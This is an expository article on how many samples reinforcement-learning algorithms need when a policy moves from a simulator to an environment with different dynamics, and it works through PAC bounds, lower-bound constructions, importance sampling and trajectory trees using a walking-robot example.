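# Sample complexity of transferring reinforcement-learning policies when the environment's dynamics change

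## What is transferred between environments, and how are samples counted?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Trials cost less in simulation than on physical machines, so engineers usually train a controller in a simulator and then run it on hardware whose physics don't exactly match. Research on transfer studies how much of the earlier learning remains useful after that move and how many new trials are needed in the second environment. The number of trials needed for near-optimal behaviour is the problem's sample complexity. Theorists try to prove that a given number is enough, or that every method needs at least a given number.

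Friction is a standard example of dynamics that change between environments. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-legged robot to walk in simulation on floors with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2. The resulting controller failed all five trials on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The team then recorded about thirty minutes of the real robot moving on the oil, used the recording to correct a learned model of how the robot moves, and retrained the controller in that model. The retrained controller succeeded in all five trials.

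A mismatch does not always reduce performance so much. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a four-legged robot at a friction of exactly 1.0, and the robot fell in three of ten trials on wet vinyl. With a second controller, trained on frictions from 0.6 to 1.0, it never fell. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, which is how far the two environments differ, from the performance gap, which is how far one controller's results differ between them. A robust controller can have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large.

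### States, actions and dynamics

Nearly all of the theory models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines an MDP with S states, A actions and a reward for each action in each state. The MDP's dynamics are the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. An episode starts in some initial state and runs for H steps, where H is the horizon. Some results let the dynamics change between steps of an episode and others keep them fixed, which matters when counting samples.

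A policy is a rule that picks an action given the state and the step. The step matters because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with episodes of H steps, where staying put earns 1/H per step and leaving earns 1 once and nothing afterwards. A policy that stays until the last step and then leaves earns almost 2, while a deterministic policy that ignores the step earns 1. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode, and an optimal policy has the highest value possible.

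The running example is a crude walking robot. Its posture is described by four quantities (trunk tilt, tilt speed, leg angle and leg speed), each divided into ten bins, which gives S = 10,000 states. The robot chooses among A = 10 motor commands at each of H = 20 steps and receives a reward of 1/20 for each step it stays upright. Each of the SA = 100,000 state-action pairs has its own list of transition probabilities. In the tabular setting, the learner treats every pair as separate, so learning about one list gives it no information about another.

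Transfer involves two MDPs: the source, where the policy or data came from, and the target, where the policy must now perform. They share states, actions, rewards and horizon and differ only in their transition dynamics P. *Adaptive Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2021) lists surface friction, payload, modelling errors and worn parts as the usual causes of such differences in robotics. The benchmark *ODRL* (2024) includes tasks that scale a simulated robot's friction to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the source value. The robot looks the same in all of these tasks, so a learner discovers the change by acting in the target.

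A learner can transfer a policy, a value function or recorded data from the source environment to the target. It can use the policy unchanged or improve it. The value function gives the total reward to expect from each state onwards. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that has a fixed set of recorded source transitions and can run episodes in the target. Starting to learn in the target from a transferred policy, value function or dataset is called a warm start.

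The simulator itself can also be transferred after some correction, but this sometimes fails badly. In a simulated version of their slippery floor, where the true friction was 0.25, Dai and colleagues fitted the simulator's friction and added mass to recorded motion. The fit gave a friction of 0.89, and the policy trained in the corrected simulator completed none of its test segments.

Sample complexity here counts only samples from the target, because simulated samples are much faster to collect than robot samples. Naik and colleagues ran 250 million simulated steps in about eleven minutes on a consumer graphics card, including three minutes of compiling. The learned model of Dai and colleagues advances fifty steps per second of robot time, so their half hour on the oil is roughly 90,000 steps.

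### The goal, and three ways to reach an environment

The standard goal is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within ε of the best achievable. In the robot example, ε = 0.1 means that the learned policy keeps the robot upright for, on average, at most two steps fewer than the best policy does. When the learner must choose from a restricted policy class Π, "best achievable" usually refers to the best policy in Π.

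The guarantees at issue are worst-case, meaning they must hold for every MDP with the given S, A and H, including ones that never arise in robotics. They also depend on how the learner is allowed to collect samples. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) classifies the ways of doing so, three of which matter most here.

With online access, the learner runs a policy from the initial state and sees the whole episode, as with a physical robot. A local simulator also lets the learner return to any state it has already visited and continue from there. A generative model returns one random next state and a reward for any state-action pair the learner queries. Simulators often come close to this, and Joshi and Chowdhary assume it for their source, which they can restart in any state. A typical transfer problem therefore has generative access to the source but only online access to the target.

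What counts as a sample depends on how the learner accesses the environment. A generative query yields one transition, while an online episode yields H transitions from states the learner cannot choose directly. Suppose the robot reaches some near-fall posture only once in a thousand episodes, even under the policy most likely to reach it. Observing one action there takes about a thousand episodes online but only one generative query, which yields a twentieth as many transitions as a single episode.

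That comparison makes online access look worse than it is, because a posture the robot almost never reaches can hardly affect the value of any policy. For tabular problems whose dynamics vary by step, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an online learner needs only the same order of samples as a learner with a generative model. (Once the states are too many to list, the kind of access matters a great deal more.)

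Papers count samples in different units. Li counts each transition as a sample under a generative model, and each episode, which may start midway, as a sample under online access or a local simulator. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts episodes under all three. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) counts generative queries in batches of H, so each batch has as much data as an episode.

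### One unit for all the bounds

From here on, a sample is one episode and the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, unless a result comes with its own units. Wang and colleagues adopt this cap on reward because it makes problems with different horizons comparable. If each step could give a reward of up to 1, an error of 0.1 would be 10% of the maximum total reward in a one-step problem but 0.5% in a twenty-step one, so the same ε would require far more precision in the longer problem.

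Much of the literature allows a reward of up to 1 at each step, and some of it counts samples in transitions. Qu and colleagues, for example, say that learning the target from scratch takes H³SA/ε² transitions when the dynamics stay fixed through the episode. Converting this bound takes two steps.

1. An episode contains H transitions, so dividing by H gives H²SA/ε² episodes. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, who took episodes as the natural unit, proved a lower bound of this form.
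2. Divide every reward by H, so that the total is at most 1. Errors shrink by the same factor: an error of ε on the old scale is ε/H on the new one. Writing ε′ for the new error, ε = Hε′, and the count becomes H²SA/(Hε′)² = SA/ε′² episodes.

Both reward scales give the same number of episodes for the robot. If each upright step paid 1, an error of two steps would be ε = 2, and H³SA/ε² would be 8,000 × 100,000 / 4 = 200 million transitions, or 10 million episodes. On the new scale, the same error is 0.1, and SA/ε² is 100,000 / 0.01 = 10 million episodes.

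Dynamics that vary by step add a factor of H, because there are HSA transition distributions to learn instead of SA. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, and ε in each row is on that row's reward scale.

| Unit and reward scale | Fixed dynamics | Dynamics that vary by step |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions, up to 1 per step | H³SA/ε² | H⁴SA/ε² |
| Episodes, up to 1 per step | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
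| Episodes, up to 1 in total | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² |

Dividing rewards by H produces problems in which no single step gives a reward above 1/H. The convention caps only the total, so it also allows one large reward, say for reaching a doorway at the last step. A lower bound proved for the rescaled problems still holds, because the convention includes those problems, but an upper bound may not hold. Wang and colleagues note that some well-known guarantees of SA/ε² grow to H²SA/ε² when the whole reward can arrive in one step.

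The formula SA/ε² applies when ε is very small, and the proven guarantees can be much worse at ordinary accuracies. For fixed dynamics and a capped total reward, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε episodes, up to logarithms, with no dependence on the horizon. For the robot at ε = 0.1, SA/ε² is 10 million and S⁸A³/ε is 10³⁶. An older bound in the paper's comparison has S²A/ε in place of S⁸A³/ε but adds a factor of log H. Even S²A/ε is a thousand times larger than SA/ε² here.

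The result of Zhang and colleagues is more useful at this size because it holds at every accuracy, and it covers fixed dynamics as a special case. With the robot's evenly spread rewards, it gives HSA/ε², or 200 million episodes. The worst-case lower bound is on the order of 10 million, so the number needed for such problems lies between the two, up to constants and logarithms. At 50 steps a second, even 10 million episodes would take a real robot 46 days of continuous walking.

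### Why the count is a puzzle

Joshi and Chowdhary expect that the number of samples warm-started learners need will still depend on S × A, because the source only gives them a better starting point. Yet they observe that most guarantees in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, do not depend on the size of the input domain.

The claim about warm starts is stated as an expectation, without a proof, but an example shows why it matters. Adding a fifth quantity to the robot's posture, again in ten bins, raises S to 100,000. The count SA/ε² also rises tenfold, to 100 million episodes, although the robot, the floor and the policy brought from the simulator are unchanged. A program that learns to label photographs needs no such increase in samples when the photographs gain more pixels, provided the set of classifiers it chooses from is no richer.

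## Why do reinforcement-learning bounds count state-action pairs?

The bound for the photograph classifier doesn't need this count because one labelled photograph tests every candidate classifier at once. Reinforcement learning loses this advantage in stages. We can see where by starting with a version of the walking robot's task that is as easy as labelling photographs, then making it harder one change at a time.

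### Learning from labelled postures

Suppose an expert has labelled n postures, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, with the correct motor command for each. The learner must choose from a finite class Π of controllers, each of which assigns a command to every posture. A controller's true error L(π) is its probability of giving the wrong command on a new posture, and its measured error L̂(π) is the share of the n labelled postures it gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns the controller π̂ with the lowest measured error, but its true error may still be higher than that of the best controller in Π, π*.

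To bound this gap, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use an argument that amounts to splitting L(π̂) − L(π*) into three parts:

- L(π̂) − L̂(π̂), the amount by which the sample understates the error of the chosen candidate;
- L̂(π̂) − L̂(π*), which is never positive, because ERM chose the lowest measured error;
- L̂(π*) − L(π*), the amount by which the sample overstates the error of the best candidate.

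If the measured errors of all candidates are simultaneously within ε/2 of their true errors, the gap is at most ε. This condition is called uniform convergence. Checking only π* would not be enough, because the candidate ERM returns depends on the sample, and ERM favours candidates whose measured errors happen to be too low.

Two standard tools show how large n must be. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single candidate fixed in advance: the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The union bound extends this to the whole class. The probability that at least one of the |Π| candidates misses by more than t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|Π|·exp(−2nt²). Setting t = ε/2 and requiring the sum to be at most δ gives

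n ≥ (2/ε²) · log(2|Π|/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. For a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 200 × 17.5, or about 3,500 labelled postures. Measuring just one candidate to the same precision takes about 740, so a million candidates cost less than five times as much as one. A million million would need about 6,300.

The derivation does not depend on the number of possible postures. Hoeffding's inequality concerns an average of n numbers, and it applies whether the postures behind them come from a list of ten thousand or from an infinite set. The argument also assumes nothing about the distribution of postures, and it doesn't require any candidate to agree with the expert. However, it only guarantees that ERM does about as well as the best candidate in Π. If all million controllers are bad, ERM with 3,500 examples finds one about as good as the least bad.

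The formula fails when Π is infinite, as it is when a controller has a setting that can take any real value. An example is a rule that triggers a recovery step whenever the trunk tilt exceeds a threshold θ. But a computer that stores θ in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ different thresholds, so the formula can be used again. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretization trick. For a class with d stored settings, it gives an upper bound of (128d + 2·log(2/δ))/ε² examples, which is about 13,500 for the tilt rule. The bound depends on the number format, though, and 32-bit storage would roughly halve it.

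The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension removes this dependence. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination. The tilt rule has infinitely many versions, but its VC dimension is 1. A single tilt can get either label, depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives "yes" to the smaller of two tilts and "no" to the larger. A finite class Π has VC dimension at most log₂|Π|, because labelling d inputs in all 2^d ways takes at least 2^d candidates. The VC dimension replaces log|Π| in the sample-size formula, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

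The VC dimension also gives a converse, which the finite-class formula does not. As Li recounts, a class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable from examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM then needs no more examples than the best possible method, up to logarithmic factors. So one number, which depends only on the class, determines how hard this kind of learning is.

### When every function is a candidate

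The number of inputs also affects the supervised-learning bound, though this isn't visible when the class is small. Suppose the engineer has no idea what a good controller looks like and admits every rule that assigns one of the A = 10 commands to each of the S = 10,000 postures. There are A^S such rules, and the logarithm of that number is S·log A, about 23,000. The ERM formula then gives about 4.6 million labelled postures instead of 3,500. Adding a fifth posture quantity multiplies S by ten and raises the figure to 46 million, the same tenfold growth as in SA/ε².

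No learning method avoids this growth in the worst case. The "no free lunch" theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book covers any learner that predicts yes-or-no labels and sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a noise-free labelling rule and a distribution of inputs for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. With 10,000 postures, the theorem applies to every learner that sees fewer than 5,000 examples.

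The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs, where m is the sample size, and all 2^(2m) ways to label them. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labelling rules can be paired so that the two rules in each pair differ only on that input. Both rules produce the same sample, so the learner gives the same answer under both and is wrong under one of them. Averaged over all rules, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs, which makes its average error at least 1/4. Some rule must give an error at least as high as the average, and the statement with 1/8 and 1/7 follows by a short calculation.

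Part of the dependence on S, the number of states, in reinforcement-learning bounds comes from the tabular learner considering every policy and treating states as unrelated, rather than from acting over time. A supervised learner that did the same would also need more samples as S grows. The two settings differ when the engineer knows enough to offer a short list of candidates, which removes the dependence on S in supervised learning.

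### One decision, with feedback only on the chosen command

Without the expert, the robot sees a posture drawn from the fixed distribution, tries one command, and observes the reward for that command but not the rewards the other nine would have earned. This is a contextual bandit, which is the same as an MDP with H = 1.

The learner can still score all candidates on the same data if it picks commands uniformly at random. Each candidate agrees with the random command in about one trial in A. Those trials test the candidate fairly because the random choice doesn't depend on the posture. Each candidate needs about 3,500 trials on which it agrees, so about 35,000 trials are enough for a million candidates, plus a small margin because the number of agreeing trials varies between candidates.

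The general rate is of order A·log(|Π|/δ)/ε². Li, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, describe it as minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate on every problem. Partial feedback multiplies the number of samples needed by the number of actions, A, but the rate still doesn't depend on the number of states, S.

As before, S appears in the bound when every policy is a candidate. For that class, Li and colleagues give a rate of A(S + log(1/δ))/ε², ignoring logarithms of the other quantities, and a matching lower bound. They were surprised that S and log(1/δ) are added, because the obvious method of running a separate experiment for each posture takes SA·log(1/δ)/ε² trials. Scoring whole policies takes fewer trials because comparing two policies takes A·log(1/δ)/ε² trials however many postures there are, and the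 union bound over all A^S policies then adds a term S·log A to the logarithm. For a failure probability of one in a billion, log(1/δ) is about 21, so separate experiments need about 21 times as many trials, up to the omitted logarithms.

### Many steps: a bandit at every leaf

With twenty steps per episode, the robot's commands affect which postures come next. Until now, no candidate controller could influence the postures, so all of them faced the same distribution. A controller that leans forward now spends its time in forward-leaning postures that a controller that leans back never reaches. The lower bound for tabular reinforcement learning relies on this dependence of postures on the controller.

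The lower bound is built from a bandit, a problem with no state and K options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. In the standard hard case, that probability is 1/2 for every arm except one, which has probability 1/2 + ε. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) gives a full proof that finding this arm takes on the order of K/ε² pulls, by comparing each hard problem with a reference problem in which every arm has probability 1/2.

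Let Nᵢ be the average number of times the learner pulls arm i in the reference problem. Making arm i the better one changes nothing the learner sees except on pulls of arm i. For small ε, the probability that the learner names arm i therefore rises by at most about ε√Nᵢ. In the reference problem, the probabilities of naming each of the K arms add up to 1, so on average they are 1/K. The pulls add up to the total T, so the Nᵢ average T/K. Averaged over all positions of the better arm, the learner's probability of success is at most about

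1/K + ε·√(T/K),

which cannot be close to 1 until T is of order K/ε².

The next step is to embed a large bandit in an MDP. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, arrange the states as a tree. At each branching point, each of the A actions leads with certainty to a different state one level down. Every action at a leaf leads to a "good" or a "bad" final state with equal probability, except for one action at one leaf, which reaches the good state with probability 1/2 + ε. Only the good state gives a reward.

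A tree with the robot's figures has about 9,000 leaves, none more than four moves from the start, with ten actions at each, or about 90,000 leaf-action pairs. Each episode goes down the tree once and tries one pair, so the learner faces a bandit with about 90,000 arms. If the good state gives a total reward of 1, solving the success formula for T shows that a learner that returns a deterministic policy needs about 8 million episodes to succeed with probability 0.95 at ε = 0.1. The better action must be better by slightly more than ε, so that no other choice is ε-optimal. The rough formula SA/ε² gives 10 million episodes for the same problem.

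For dynamics that vary by step, Domingues and colleagues add a waiting state above the tree. The robot can stay there for any number of steps up to a limit, and the special action works only at one particular step. The learner must now find the right leaf, action and step, so the number of arms is of order HSA. When the reward at each step can be as high as 1, their theorem shows that the learner needs at least H³SA·log(1/δ)/(3456ε²) episodes, which is of order HSA/ε² on the scale used here. The constant 3456 makes the bound numerically weak, and the theorem covers only ε up to 1/24 on this scale. Unlike the calculation with 8 million episodes, it allows the learner to return a randomised policy.

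In these hard problems, the learner may know the tree, the rewards and every transition probability except one. It only has to find the better action, but that alone takes on the order of SA/ε² samples. This is also why a source environment that is almost correct may not save any samples.

The tree also shows why generative access saves so little in tabular problems. A learner with a generative model can query any leaf without walking down the tree, but a query at one leaf gives no information about the others. For such a learner, Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) proved a lower bound of order HSA·log(1/δ)/ε² queries, on the scale used here, in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*.

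### Why SA/ε² episodes are also enough

The usual way to prove an upper bound of the same order is to analyze an algorithm that explores by optimism. One such algorithm is UCBVI, from 2017, whose analysis *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) sets out step by step. Before each episode, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions seen so far. It adds a bonus to the reward of every state-action pair, and the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the pair. It then computes the best policy for the estimated model with these bonuses and runs it for one episode.

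The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, the value computed in the model is at least the true optimal value. The policy's shortfall in an episode is then at most the sum of the bonuses along its path, up to a constant factor and smaller terms. A poor episode therefore passes through pairs with large bonuses, and visiting those pairs shrinks their bonuses.

Adding up the bonuses gives the sample complexity. Let σ measure how much the future reward varies with the random next state after a given pair. Over N visits to that pair, the bonuses add up to at most about 2σ√N. The sum over all pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly. With total reward capped at 1, this maximum is about √(SA·K) after K episodes, ignoring logarithms. The average shortfall per episode is then √(SA/K), which falls to ε when K = SA/ε² (or HSA/ε² if the dynamics vary by step). The bound counts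 state-action pairs because each pair's estimate has its own bonus, which visits to other pairs do not reduce.

Earlier algorithms of this kind all carried extra logarithmic factors. Zamir and colleagues removed them by letting the logarithm inside the bonus shrink as visits accumulate. Their method is the first whose total shortfall over many episodes matches the lower bound up to a constant. For the PAC goal, it matches H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² (with rewards of up to 1 per step) when ε is small enough and δ is not extremely small. For the robot, ε must be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the scale used here, so at ε = 0.1 the result is only of theoretical interest.

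For fixed dynamics and total reward capped at 1, *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) proves an upper bound of SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The SA/ε² term equals the lower bound for a contextual bandit with S contexts, and it dominates once ε is below about 1/S. At that accuracy, planning over many steps takes almost no more episodes than the bandit, provided that the learner considers every policy in both problems. Some theorists had conjectured that, even with this cap on reward, the number of episodes needed must grow in proportion to the episode length H.

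### Why a short list of candidates does not help

But long episodes also make the engineer's knowledge nearly worthless in the worst case. In the tree, Π could contain one policy for each leaf-action pair, which goes to that leaf and takes that action, for a total of 90,000 policies. Adding policies that differ from these only at states they never reach can bring the total to a million. Supervised learning with a class of this size needs 3,500 examples. In the tree, the learner still needs about 8 million episodes, because Π contains a policy for every place the better action could be, and an episode spent at one leaf doesn't test policies that go to other leaves.

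Krishnamurthy and colleagues built a more extreme example. The robot must give one secret sequence of H commands, choosing from A possible commands at each step. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if every command is right, and with probability 1/2 otherwise. The robot observes only the step number, so it cannot tell whether it has made a mistake. Each of the A^H possible sequences is therefore a separate arm, and the robot needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. With ten possible commands and twenty steps, A^H is 10²⁰. Its natural logarithm is only 46, so supervised learning with a class of that size would need about 10,000 examples.

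The problem has only 2H underlying states, "still right" and "already wrong" at each step. If the robot could see its current state, a tabular method would need SA/ε² episodes, about 40,000 for 40 states and 10 commands. One can build an equally hard MDP with visible states by giving every history of commands its own state. The number of states is then of the same order as the number of command sequences, so seeing the state no longer reduces the number of episodes needed.

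A general statement covers both constructions. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, present it as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of the no-free-lunch theorem: for some policy classes, any learner needs on the order of

min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε²

samples, even with a generative model. The class size enters as |Π| and not as log|Π|.

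The bound is nearly tight because three simple methods each achieve one of its terms, up to logarithmic factors and, for SA, a factor of H. The learner can run each candidate separately for about 1/ε² episodes and keep the best, which takes |Π|/ε² episodes in total. It can ignore the list and use a tabular algorithm, which takes at most HSA/ε² episodes. Or it can use importance sampling, choosing commands at random and using the episodes that happen to match each candidate, as in the contextual bandit. A random episode matches a given candidate at all H steps with probability 1/A^H, so this method takes A^H/ε² episodes.

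The ERM proof still works for an MDP, but each data item takes many more samples. ERM needs items that can each test every candidate, as a labelled posture does in supervised learning. For an MDP, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe an item they call a "world", which contains one sampled next state for every combination of state, action and step. Any policy can be run in a world from start to finish, and since it never uses the same entry twice, its reward there is an unbiased estimate of its value. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply as before, and about 3,500 worlds are enough for a million candidates. But a single world for the robot takes HSA = 2 million queries to a generative model, so the whole set takes 7 billion, as many transitions as in 350 million episodes.

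The learner can also score every policy with a trajectory tree, which starts at the initial state and samples one outcome for every action at every step. The tree has about A^H branches, regardless of S. The learner can cover every state or every action sequence, whichever takes fewer samples. If testing each of the |Π| policies separately takes fewer samples than either, it can do that instead.

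The table gives the cost of each version of the robot's task at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| What the learner observes | A million candidates | Every policy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct command for each sampled posture | 3,500 postures | 4.6 million postures |
| The reward of one command, one step | 35,000 trials | 46 million trials |
| One episode of twenty steps, worst case | of order 10 million episodes | of order 10 million episodes |

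The figures for one step include the constants from the ERM derivation, while those for twenty steps omit constants and logarithms, so the right-hand column does not mean that twenty steps need fewer samples than one. In the left-hand column, for a million candidates, min{A^H, |Π|, SA} is the smallest of 10²⁰, 10⁶ and 10⁵. The number of state-action pairs therefore determines how many samples are needed, and the engineer's list saves none compared with admitting every policy.

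A fifth posture quantity raises SA to a million, the same as |Π|. After that, the number of episodes needed stops growing, because testing the million candidate policies one at a time now takes the fewest episodes. In supervised learning, the number of samples needed stays at 3,500 throughout. For a controller that works from camera images and has millions of adjustable weights, both SA and |Π| are astronomically large, which leaves the bound of A^H/ε², or 10²² episodes.

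All of this holds for the worst class of a given size, and some large classes are far easier. Jia and colleagues give an example with two commands, 0 and 1. Each candidate gives command 1 in one posture at one particular step, and command 0 everywhere else. With enough postures, the formula min{A^H, |Π|, SA} gives 2^H. Yet on the order of H³·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, are enough, however many postures there are. Because no candidate gives command 1 more than once in an episode, the learner can run one controller that always gives 0 and, for each step, one that gives 1 at that step in every posture. Together, these H + 1 controllers produce every kind of episode that any candidate can produce.

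This class is easy because its policies can bring about only a few different courses of events. Jia and colleagues measure this property with the spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at a single step in any deterministic MDP. For this class, the spanning capacity is at most H + 1.

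## Can one set of trajectories score every policy?

A trajectory records the robot's postures, commands and rewards during one episode. If an engineer runs one controller on the new floor for 3,500 episodes and averages the total rewards, that average is almost certainly within 0.05 of the controller's true value. But the engineer learns little from it about the next controller on the list, which would have given different commands, put the robot in different postures and earned different rewards.

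Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to the policy's effect on the distribution of episodes, whereas in supervised learning the choice of predictor does not affect the distribution of labelled examples.

A union bound over Π does not fix this. It adds up the probabilities that each candidate's average strays from its expected value, so that expected value must be the candidate's value. Wang and colleagues state such a bound for a finite class, with an error that shrinks as √(log|Π|/n), but the n episodes must come from the policy whose value they estimate. For a million candidates, that means 3,500 episodes each, or 3.5 billion in total. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, call running separate episodes for each candidate a "straw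 man".

Most practical learners update the policy after each batch of episodes and collect the next batch with the updated policy. The episodes then depend on one another, so there is no obvious way to split them into training and test sets.

The remedies below all keep the ERM argument but change the data item. The goal is an item that gives every candidate policy a score whose expected value is that policy's true value.

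### Random commands

Importance sampling from random commands is one way to get such a score. Its estimate from n random episodes is

V̂(π) = (A^H / n) · Σᵢ 1{π agrees with episode i} · Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the total reward of episode i. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if π would have given the recorded command at every step, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot has two commands, left and right, and each episode lasts three steps. An engineer records 80 episodes, choosing each command by a fair coin toss and giving a reward of 1 if the robot is upright at the end. One candidate policy always steps towards the side to which the robot is tilting. To score it, the engineer checks whether it would have given the same commands in the recorded postures. Each command matches with probability 1/2, whatever the posture, so a whole episode matches with probability 1/8, and each matching episode is given a weight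 of 8. If ten episodes match and the robot stayed upright in six of them, the estimate is 8/80 × 6 = 0.6. The other 70 episodes count as zero for this candidate but can still match other candidates.

The estimate is unbiased because the coin flips don't depend on the posture, so the matching episodes have the same distribution as episodes the candidate would have produced. Peshkin and Shelton, in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, derive the general version, in which any known policy may collect the data. The probability of a trajectory is the product of one factor from the policy's choice of actions and another from the environment's response. The environment's factor cancels in the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two policies, so the learner can compute the ratio and use it as a weight without knowing the dynamics. This is useful when the new floor's dynamics are unknown.

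Jia and colleagues show that the number of episodes needed is of order A^H·log|Π|/ε², which grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate policies. In the three-step example, getting 3,500 matching episodes for each of a million candidates takes about 28,000 random episodes. For the walking robot, with ten commands and twenty steps, it takes 3.5 × 10²³ random episodes.

Collecting the data with a better policy than a coin flip helps only if the candidate policies resemble the one that collected the data. Peshkin and Shelton analyse a weighted estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights and so has lower variance but some bias. They assume that every policy gives each action a probability between c and C. A key step in their proof limits how far one of N trajectories of H steps can move the estimate. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the limit is 1/(1 + N·(c/C)^H). If c = 0.1,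 C = 0.9 and H = 20, then (C/c)^H is about 10¹⁹, and a single trajectory can dominate the estimate until N reaches that size. If all the policies choose actions with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, the same factor is only about 55. Peshkin and Shelton call the dependence on the horizon weak, which seems right only for policy classes with such a narrow range of probabilities.

Recordings of the transferred controller on the new floor are a poor basis for ranking alternatives to it. If the controller is deterministic, an episode has an importance weight of zero for every candidate that would have given a different command at any point in it.

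Sampling mostly near the policy that currently looks best can also lead a learner away from a better one. Peshkin and Shelton illustrate this with a one-step problem that has two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0, while the other gives −10 in 99% of trials and +1,090 in the rest, for an average of 1. A learner that samples near the best-looking policy soon avoids the better action, and in their simulations it did much worse than a learner that sampled policies uniformly at random. In a mirrored problem, where the worse action usually gives a good reward but occasionally gives −990, sampling near the best-looking policy did slightly better than uniform sampling.

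### Trees of possible episodes

With a generative model, the learner can try several actions from the same state, so it no longer has to wait for recorded actions that match a policy's choices. Kearns and colleagues build a trajectory tree rooted at the initial state. The learner queries the model once for each of the A actions there, and the sampled next states become the root's children. It repeats this at every child until the tree is H levels deep. A deterministic policy picks one action at each node, so it follows a single path to a leaf, and its score on the tree is the total reward along that path.

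The path a policy takes through a tree has the same distribution as an episode run with that policy, so the score is unbiased. One tree can therefore be used to score every candidate, and by the ERM argument 3,500 independent trees are enough for a million candidates.

Kearns and colleagues also cover infinite classes, through the VC dimension. Two policies can get different scores on a tree only if they choose differently at some node. With two actions, m trees hold roughly m·2^H nodes, and a class of VC dimension d can label that many points in at most (e·m·2^H/d)^d ways. The union bound can then run over this number of distinct behaviours instead of over infinitely many policies. (A full proof needs extra steps, since the behaviours depend on the sampled trees.) The logarithm of the number is

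d · (H·log 2 + log(e·m/d)),

which grows only linearly with H. For the rule that triggers a recovery step above some trunk tilt, d is 1. With twenty steps and a few thousand trees the logarithm is about 23, compared with 14 for a million candidates.

The method's drawback is the size of each tree. With twenty steps, a tree takes about 2 million queries if there are two commands and about 10²⁰ if there are ten. However, the method works even when the policy observes only part of the state. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a lift controller that observes only which call buttons people have pressed, while the simulator tracks every waiting passenger.

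A learner that searches the class one candidate at a time can avoid building whole trees. It generates a node only when the current candidate reaches it, so scoring one candidate on 3,500 trees takes at most 70,000 queries. The search may use earlier scores to choose the next candidate, because the uniform guarantee covers every candidate on the same trees, including the one where the search stops. The query count no longer has the exponential factor, but it grows with the number of candidates tried, so searching a thousand candidates takes up to 70 million queries.

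Nobody can return a real robot to exactly its earlier posture and speeds to try a second command. For this case, Kearns and colleagues give a second method that uses only episodes of random commands from the start state. The amount of data it needs also grows linearly with the VC dimension and exponentially with the horizon.

### Replaying the same luck

A simulator is a program that gets its randomness from a random number generator. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) use this to shrink the tree. Suppose the simulated robot slips with probability 1/3 after some command. The program draws a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and makes the robot slip if p is at most 1/3. Ng and Jordan require a program that accepts p as an input, so that the next state is a fixed function g(s, a, p). Most simulators need only a small change to accept it.

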